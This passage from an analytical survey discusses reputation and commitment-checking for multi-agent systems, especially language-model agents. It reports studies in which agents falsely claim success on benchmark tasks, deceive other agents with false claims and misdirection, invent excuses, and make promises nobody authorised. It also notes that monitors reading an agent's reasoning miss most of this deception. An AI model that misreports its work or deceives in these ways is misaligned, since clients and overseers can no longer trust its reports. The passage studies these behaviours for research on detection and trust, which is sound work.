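| Who observes | A random volunteer | All players see the moves, but only the wronged partner responds | Everyone |
| Who pays | Users, through fees and the work of checking | The punisher, in lost chances of winning | The two partners, for the arrangement |
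| What a violator loses | Its post and one token | Future contracts, or some of its chance of winning | The trust of almost all observers |
| Effect of a new identity | The agent starts with no tokens | Players cannot change identity during a game | The agent would be trusted again |

Agents in the Diplomacy experiments and in Krellner and Han's model can observe each other without using any resources. If observing did use resources, each agent would prefer to leave it to the others, and the threat of a bad reputation would weaken. Tokens solve this problem only for violations that a single check can prove.

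*Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) examines using taxes to fund a group of observers who publish a shared verdict on each individual. A public verdict removes the disagreements that Krellner and Han wanted to avoid. Under the Stern Judging rule, which approves of helping good individuals and refusing to help bad ones, cooperation collapses if everyone relies on a private opinion. In an open agent system, however, an agent could leave before paying a tax, just as it could with a fine. The system would have to collect the tax in advance, as the token scheme does with its posting fee.

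## 2025 and 2026: language-model agents that promise and report in ordinary language

The designs of 2016 to 2023 relied on commitments with a fixed meaning. A Diplomacy contract listed the permitted moves, so a program could check it by comparing two lists. Agents built on large language models, which are programs that learn from text to read and write ordinary language, can make promises and reports in any words, without the shared formal language that Muller and Vercouter's method assumed. But someone has to work out what such an agent has committed to before checking it.

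### From a sentence to a commitment

Suppose Agents 1 and 5 in the cinema network now run on language models. At 2 pm, Agent 1 asks Agent 5 to keep an eye on the Royal, because its user is setting off around six. Agent 5 replies, "Sure, I'll shout if anything changes." At 5 pm, the Royal moves *Shrek* from 8.30 pm to 9.15 pm. At 5.40 pm, Agent 5 writes that it might be worth checking the Royal's website.

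A program that monitors promises would have to take four steps to decide whether Agent 5 kept this one:

| Step | Result here | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Find the promise | "I'll shout" commits Agent 5 to Agent 1 | The program takes it for small talk, or takes "I'll try" for a promise |
| Fix the content | Agent 5 will tell Agent 1 if the show time changes | "Anything" might also cover prices or sold-out seats |
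| Fix the deadline | About 6 pm | Agent 5's own message contains no time |
| Match the evidence | The time changed at 5 pm, and a message arrived at 5.40 pm | The message may or may not count as the promised notice |

Because the deadline appears only in Agent 1's request, a program that reads each message separately will record a promise with no deadline, and such a promise can never be broken. The last step, judging whether the promise was kept, is the hardest in this example. Agent 5's message arrived on time and concerned the right cinema, but it did not say that the show time had changed. A strict reader would call the promise broken, and a lenient one would call it kept.

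Errors accumulate over the steps. A program that gets each of the four steps right 90% of the time gets all four right only 66% of the time, if its errors are independent. Even a program that correctly judged 90% of kept promises and 90% of broken ones would accuse many honest agents if most agents kept their word. If agents broke 50 of 1,000 promises, it would catch 45 of those but also report 95 kept promises as broken, so about two-thirds of its accusations would be wrong.

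A challenge of the kind Muller and Vercouter proposed would clear some of the honest agents, but ordinary language also makes it easier for a guilty agent to defend itself. Agent 5 could say it meant only a cancellation. A monitor could prevent this dispute by restating the promise in precise terms when Agent 5 makes it and asking Agent 5 to confirm. That would turn the sentence back into a formal commitment, but it requires extra messages, and an agent that expects to break its promise may prefer to stay vague.

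### Extracting proposals from Diplomacy messages

In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues automated the extraction, but only for messages in which one Diplomacy player asks another to give particular orders, as when Austria asks Italy for support in Serbia. Their method, CTRL-D, translates the message into a formal notation for sentence meaning, then identifies the orders that the sender wants from the recipient and the orders that the sender promises to give in return.

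CTRL-D next estimates whether the proposal is too good to be true. It calculates three differences using the part of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, that estimates how well a player will do after a given set of moves. The numbers in the last column come from an invented example in which Italy's prospects are 0.30 if both players follow the proposal, 0.24 if only Austria does and 0.15 if only Italy does, while Austria's are 0.35 if only Italy follows it and 0.22 if neither does.

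| Value | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Recipient's prospects if both follow the proposal, minus its prospects if only the sender does | 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06 |
| Switch | Recipient's prospects if both follow it, minus its prospects if only the recipient does | 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 |
| Edge | Sender's prospects if only the recipient follows it, minus its prospects if neither does | 0.35 − 0.22 = 0.13 |

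In this example, Italy has a reason to accept, Italy would lose a lot if Austria broke its word, and Austria would gain by breaking it. A small neural network combines the three values with the wording of the message and decides whether to flag it.

In the 2022 Diplomacy experiments, an agent learned of a broken contract only when the players revealed their moves. CTRL-D can warn the recipient of a message before then, but its three values measure temptation, which some players resist. In the main test, its only false alarm was about a German player who could have gained by betraying Russia but did what the message had proposed.

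That test used 1,000 messages from games in which people had marked their own lies. CTRL-D raised 20 alarms, of which 19 were correct, and so caught 24% of the 80 lies in the sample. Wongkamjan and colleagues had wanted to flag as many possible lies as they could, but their detector rarely raised an alarm. They also used a language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, to judge the messages directly. It caught 55% of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of its alarms were correct. The model is small and old by the standards of 2026, so its poor result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

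CTRL-D extracted no proposal from 41 of the 61 lies it missed. These were lies such as feigned loyalty and false excuses, rather than promises about moves. When people corrected the extracted proposals in the other 20 by hand, the share of lies caught rose only to 30%. Better extraction would therefore help somewhat, but a method that looks for broken agreements will still miss most lies when most of them don't involve an agreement.

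The researchers then applied CTRL-D to messages from a collection of 40,000 games that Meta supplied. Human reviewers compared each flagged promise with the orders the sender later gave, and found that 73% of the alarms were correct. Keeping false alarms low makes sense in a reputation system, since each one harms an honest agent. But if observers catch only 24% of lies, a sanction has to exceed about four times the liar's gain to deter lying.

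### Checking an agent's report of success

When a language-model agent finishes a job, it usually reports how the job went. A report such as "all checks pass" is a dialectical commitment, and an unusually easy one to extract, because nearly every such report makes the same claim. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, tested these reports against the work itself. They used Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in which a separate program grades each agent's output against an expert's answer. Their procedure for detecting false reports has four steps:

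1. A pattern-matching program reads the agent's last message and records whether it claims success.
2. The researchers run the benchmark's grading program again on the output that the agent saved.
3. If the agent claimed success and the second grading confirms a failure, they count the claim as false. If they cannot run the grading program again, they leave the case undecided.
4. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews each false claim three times, and the majority decides whether to uphold it and how serious it was.

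The second grading matters because the original score may be wrong. For each model, between two and nine of the benchmark's recorded passes failed the second grading, and one or two recorded failures passed. Without this step, a benchmark error could make an honest agent appear to be lying.

Five models attempted 108 tasks, of which 97 could be graded again. All five made false claims of success:

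| Model | False claims in 97 tasks | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 | 2 |

In a hard claim, the agent says it has verified work that contains a concrete defect, such as a missing file or a wrong value. A soft claim is typically an exaggeration, in which the agent says that every check passes when its own figures already fall short. The labels measure how serious the defect was. They can mislead as a guide to honesty, because an agent that makes a soft claim may have had the contrary evidence available, while one that makes a hard claim may have overlooked the defect.

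Extraction worked well for this narrow type of message. Two human annotators agreed on 48 of 50 final messages when judging whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had claimed success. The pattern-matching program scored 0.91 against their joint verdict, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses.

Sediqin and colleagues call these claims "confirmed lies" but say the label means only that a report was false, not that the agent knew it was false. Muller and Vercouter's confirmed lie doesn't establish intent either, but it requires a challenge, whereas these agents get no chance to explain themselves. The evidence here is stronger in one respect, though, because the second grading compares the claim with the work itself and not just with another claim.

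The researchers repeated the study on Terminal-Bench, a set of technical command-line tasks, using runs from its public leaderboard. They checked every false claim by hand and found no mistakes. Claude Opus 5 reported success on 47% of the tasks it failed, and its successor, Opus 5.5, did so on 25%. The same share fell from 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 31% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

A client that has just received a report of success needs to know how often such reports are false, which depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on how it reports failure. If both Claude models also claimed success on every task they passed, about 36% of Opus 5's success reports (16 of 45) and about 10% of Opus 5.5's (5 of 48) were false. The newer model's reports are more reliable partly because it fails less often.

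An accurate report can also hide a broken promise. One task about genetic variants required GPT-5.6 Sol to compute the answer, but it copied a value that appeared in the instructions. It still received full marks and truthfully claimed success. Checking only the report would have missed this, but Sediqin and colleagues caught it with a separate check that traces where each answer came from.

One checked result is also a weak basis for a reputation. When the researchers ran 50 of the tasks five times with each model, between 18% and 46% of the tasks did not get the same grade (pass, partial credit or fail) in all five runs. An agent that reports honestly and succeeds in half its attempts might earn a good or a bad rating depending on which attempt an observer saw.

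The method also needs a trustworthy grading program and the agent's saved output, both of which a benchmark supplies. Agent 1 has neither when Agent 4 tells it that a film is not showing. Some clients could demand something similar, though, such as a set of tests that delivered software must pass.

### Misleading others with true statements

Many of the claims agents make have no program to check them. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which agents have to give reasons for what they want. Four employees have their personal agents divide up two tasks in the company's chat system. Bob has to work on the first task and Dan on the second, and each needs one of two data scientists, Alice and Carol. Both women have told colleagues privately that they refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them and made sexist comments. The agents can read those messages,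 but their instructions forbid them to reveal or hint at anything an employee has shared in private.

Both agents therefore tend to ask for the task with Dan, and Dan's agent presses them for the actual obstacle. Each agent can then give a false or misleading reason, reveal the private one, refuse to give a reason, or give in and accept the task with Bob. Unless the other agent gives in, it cannot be honest, keep the secret and get the task with Dan all at once.

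Taraz and colleagues define deception by behaviour. An agent deceives if it systematically attempts to make another agent believe something false, whether or not it intends to mislead. This covers false claims and misdirection, in which an agent makes only true statements but presents a substitute reason as the real one. For example, suppose Alice has told a colleague, Emily, that she is unprepared for the task with Dan. An agent makes a false claim if it says Alice is well suited to the task. If it instead says she would like the chance to learn something new, that may be true, but it is misdirection because that is not why the agent is asking.

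The researchers ran the scenario ten times with each of seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. That gave 140 agents speaking for Alice or Carol, of which 135 tried to avoid Bob:

| What the agent did | Agents |
|---|---|
| Made at least one false claim | 41 |
| Misdirected without a false claim | 66 |
| Neither | 28 |

A contradiction test could catch some of the 41 agents. Alice told Emily that she was unprepared, and her agent then told the team the opposite. If Alice and her agent count as one debtor, this is a contradiction in sending. But Emily is outside the team and never sees the second statement, and Dan's agent never sees the first. Someone with access to all the messages could catch at most the 41, or 38% of the 107 agents that deceived. The test would miss the other 66 because they only misdirected and contradicted nothing.

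The researchers counted misdirection only if the agent's reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts, showed that the stated reason was not the real one. The definition does not mention intent, but in practice this label depended on something close to it. An agent's reasoning is private in an open system. It was also unavailable for the two closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so their counts of misdirection are not strictly comparable. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 4 of 20 cases and misdirected in 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol made false claims in 2 and did not deceive in 11.

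Even an agent's reasoning is uncertain evidence of what it believed. In 20 of the 41 cases with a false claim, the agent had noted that the claim was false before making it. In 18 of those 20, it then argued against its own doubt, for example by deciding that Carol's experience with statistics made the claim legitimate. A monitor that searched the reasoning for a plan to deceive would miss most of these cases.

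### Excuses made true in advance

In a second experiment, Alice's agent could create its own excuse. A colleague, George, asks whether Alice is free at 4 pm. Soon afterwards, Bob proposes 4 pm, his only free time, for the first meeting on his task. If the agent has accepted George's request, it can truthfully tell the team that Alice is booked.

GPT-5.6 Sol presented the appointment as fixed and used it to turn down Bob's task in 8 of 10 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 and two of the open-weight models did so in at most two runs. In a control version where Alice had no objection to Bob, her agent usually asked George to move the appointment, so the agents could evidently treat it as flexible.

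A record of commitments would make this excuse more convincing because it would show a real commitment to George. Taraz and colleagues exposed the deception by running the same situation without the motive, which an observer of a single conversation cannot do. A suspicious observer could ask George whether he would mind moving the appointment. His answer would test whether the obstacle was real, but it would not show why the agent had mentioned it.

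### Rules that conflict and promises without authority

Norms against disclosure can encourage deception. When the agents had no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of them revealed the objection to Bob, and 62% deceived someone. Under the standard instruction, 29% revealed it and 80% deceived someone. Under a stricter instruction, only 1% revealed it, and the share that deceived someone stayed at about 79%. The agents could have kept the secret honestly by refusing to give a reason, but most runs where they did this ended in deadlock, and only 16 of 70 produced a valid division of the work.

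Taraz and colleagues also told some agents never to lie on Alice's behalf, but 28 to 30 of 100 agents made false claims with or without the instruction. In the terms introduced at the start, the instruction regulates the agents but does not regiment them.

The designers had Dan's agent demand reasons because the other agents could otherwise have stated a preference without lying or revealing their secrets. This bears on McBurney and Parsons's idea of contestability. A right to challenge gives observers more statements to check, but it can also push an agent with a legitimate secret to make something up.

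Across all nine models, 31 of 180 agents also offered the other data scientist a favour that no employee had authorised, such as help with a review or a project handover. In one run, Carol's agent promised Alice access to meetings that Carol did not attend.

If Carol's agent promises that Carol will review Alice's work and Carol declines, a monitor has to decide whether Carol or her agent is the debtor. This question rarely came up when agents traded only messages. Blaming Carol would damage her reputation for a promise she never made, but if nobody is answerable, Alice cannot rely on the promise. Agents could avoid this problem by stating whether they were authorised to make a commitment, and others could check that claim with the employee.

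All these results come from one scenario, and the two agents in each run influenced each other, so Taraz and colleagues do not treat the rates as estimates of how often the models deceive in general.

### What reputation memory did in a sustainability game

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of extraction by having agents declare their intentions in a fixed form. Their game has 20 agents, all run by GPT-5 mini. Each agent owns industrial, green and military blocks and can attack a neighbour to take some of its productive blocks. Industrial blocks deplete a shared stock called the biosphere, and so do military blocks if an agent has more of them than green ones. Everyone loses if the stock runs out. The experimenters falsely told the agents that they could restore the biosphere.

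On each turn, an agent could announce which neighbour it would attack on the next turn, or that it would attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did:

| Type | Announcement | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Honest peace | No attack | No attack |
| Honest threat | Attack on one agent | Attack on that agent |
| Bluff | Attack on one agent | No attack |
| Diversion | Attack on one agent | Attack on a different agent |
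| Backstab | No attack | Attack |

Bhandary and colleagues count the last three types as lies. By this measure, 44% of announcements were lies when the instructions did not mention lying, and 65% when the instructions explicitly allowed it. Diversions accounted for most of the increase, rising from 17% to 34%.

These figures probably overstate how much the agents lied in the ordinary sense. An agent might announce an attack, then call it off after seeing its neighbour build up its forces. The researchers would record a bluff, although the agent may have intended to attack when it made the announcement, and the game gave it no way to cancel the announcement. A threat is also an odd kind of commitment, because the threatened agent is better off if it isn't carried out. Backstabs, the type most like a broken promise, made up only 0.4% to 2% of announcements.

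The researchers then varied two things independently. Some agents received permission to lie, and some received a summary of how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions. The table shows how much of the biosphere was left at the end:

| | No reputation memory | Reputation memory |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention lying | 40% | 54% |
| Instructions permit lying | 46% | 61% |

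Memory raised the result by about 15 percentage points in both rows. The biosphere collapsed in 13% of runs without memory and in none with it. This is some evidence that a record of past conduct can help a group of language-model agents. It is weaker evidence that reputation makes agents honest, because memory made backstabs even rarer but left the overall rate of lies largely unchanged. Agents may have used the record to decide whose announcements to believe, but the experiment does not isolate that effect.

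Permission to lie also left 6 or 7 points more of the biosphere intact and raised the average survival rate, for example from 26% to 40% without memory. The amount of biosphere left is therefore a poor measure of the benefits of honesty. Under the game's rules, a successful attack destroys military blocks on both sides, and a surplus of military blocks depletes the biosphere. Agents with permission to lie attacked more often, so lying may have helped preserve the biosphere by causing fights that destroyed military blocks.

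The experiment compared instructions that permitted lying with instructions that neither permitted nor prohibited it. A false announcement therefore broke no stated norm in either condition. The experiment does not show how agents would behave under a rule against false announcements, which is the case that matters for a normative system.

Some of the published numbers also seem inconsistent, which is another reason for caution. The four results in the table average about 50%, but the paper gives 42.3% for all the runs with announcements. Both figures could be right if most runs came from the cells with low results, but the survival rates fit cells of equal size. Similarly, according to the abstract, telling agents the true level of the biosphere reduced its depletion, but in the detailed results, doing so lowered the share left from 73% to 57% when the initial stock was large.

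The reputation summary was also about as good as such a record can be. The simulation automatically compared each announcement with the next action, so no witness could lie about a neighbour and no program had to interpret a sentence. But the summary measured only consistency, so an agent with four harmless bluffs in ten announcements would look worse than one with a single backstab.

### Reputations written by language models

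Reputations can also be written in ordinary language. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) presented RepuNet in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). Each agent in RepuNet writes a short description of every agent it has dealt with and adds a score from −1 to 1. After each encounter, the language model rewrites the description and decides whether to keep the other agent as a future partner. Agents can gossip about a partner, and the listeners update their own descriptions. Each agent also keeps a description of its own reputation.

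The researchers tested groups of 20 agents, run by GPT-4o mini, in three situations. Agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, or invested money with one another. The investment game involves a promise. One agent proposes how it will share the proceeds, the other hands over its money, and the first can then keep to the proposal or not. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds:

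| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Keeping a record of partners accounted for most of the difference, and gossip added only two to four points. This is to be expected in a group of 20, where agents soon meet one another. In a large open system, an agent would have to rely much more on what others told it.

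Ren and colleagues report that about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, unlike human gossip. Agents that hear mostly praise learn little about whom to avoid, a problem eBay's ratings also have. None of the three situations included organised false praise of the kind that overwhelmed Sen's helpful agents. Language-model agents could make such praise more persuasive by inventing plausible details for each listener.

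RepuNet has no fixed rewards and sanctions from which a designer could calculate how much cheating it allows. A language model determines how much each betrayal matters, and two agents may draw different conclusions from the same event. However, unlike a score of −0.4, a written description such as "twice kept more than its agreed share" can record what an agent did, specifically enough for that agent to dispute it.

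### Public registries

RepuNet's records belong to individual agents in one simulation. An agent that meets strangers on the open internet would need records that anyone can consult. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers maintain), provides for three public registries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how they are meant to work together:

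- The identity registry lists agents so that clients can find them.
- The reputation registry collects clients' feedback after a job. It stores a short signal on the blockchain and leaves detailed evidence to files kept elsewhere.
- The validation registry records assessments by independent validators.

In the cinema network, Agent 1 could look up Agent 4 before relying on it and leave feedback afterwards. The short signal would give Agent 1 only another client's verdict, but a file containing Agent 4's signed messages would provide evidence. The blockchain can preserve the feedback but cannot verify it.

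By mid-2026, the registries held little that clients could rely on. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no live validation registry on the blockchains it covered, so clients lacked the independent assessments that were supposed to supplement feedback. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), citing empirical work from the same year, reports that many registered agents were placeholders and that only a small subset had richer evidence.

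A registered name also reveals little about the program behind it, because an owner can replace the language model while the agent keeps its name and ratings. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol misreported its failures half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so ratings earned with the newer model would be misleading if the owner later switched to the older one to save money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an identity should tie together the operator, the model or software version, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. Clients would then have to decide how much of an agent's record still counts after each change of model. Discarding all of it would turn an established agent into a newcomer with every update, while keeping all of it would let an owner build a good reputation with one model and exploit it with another.
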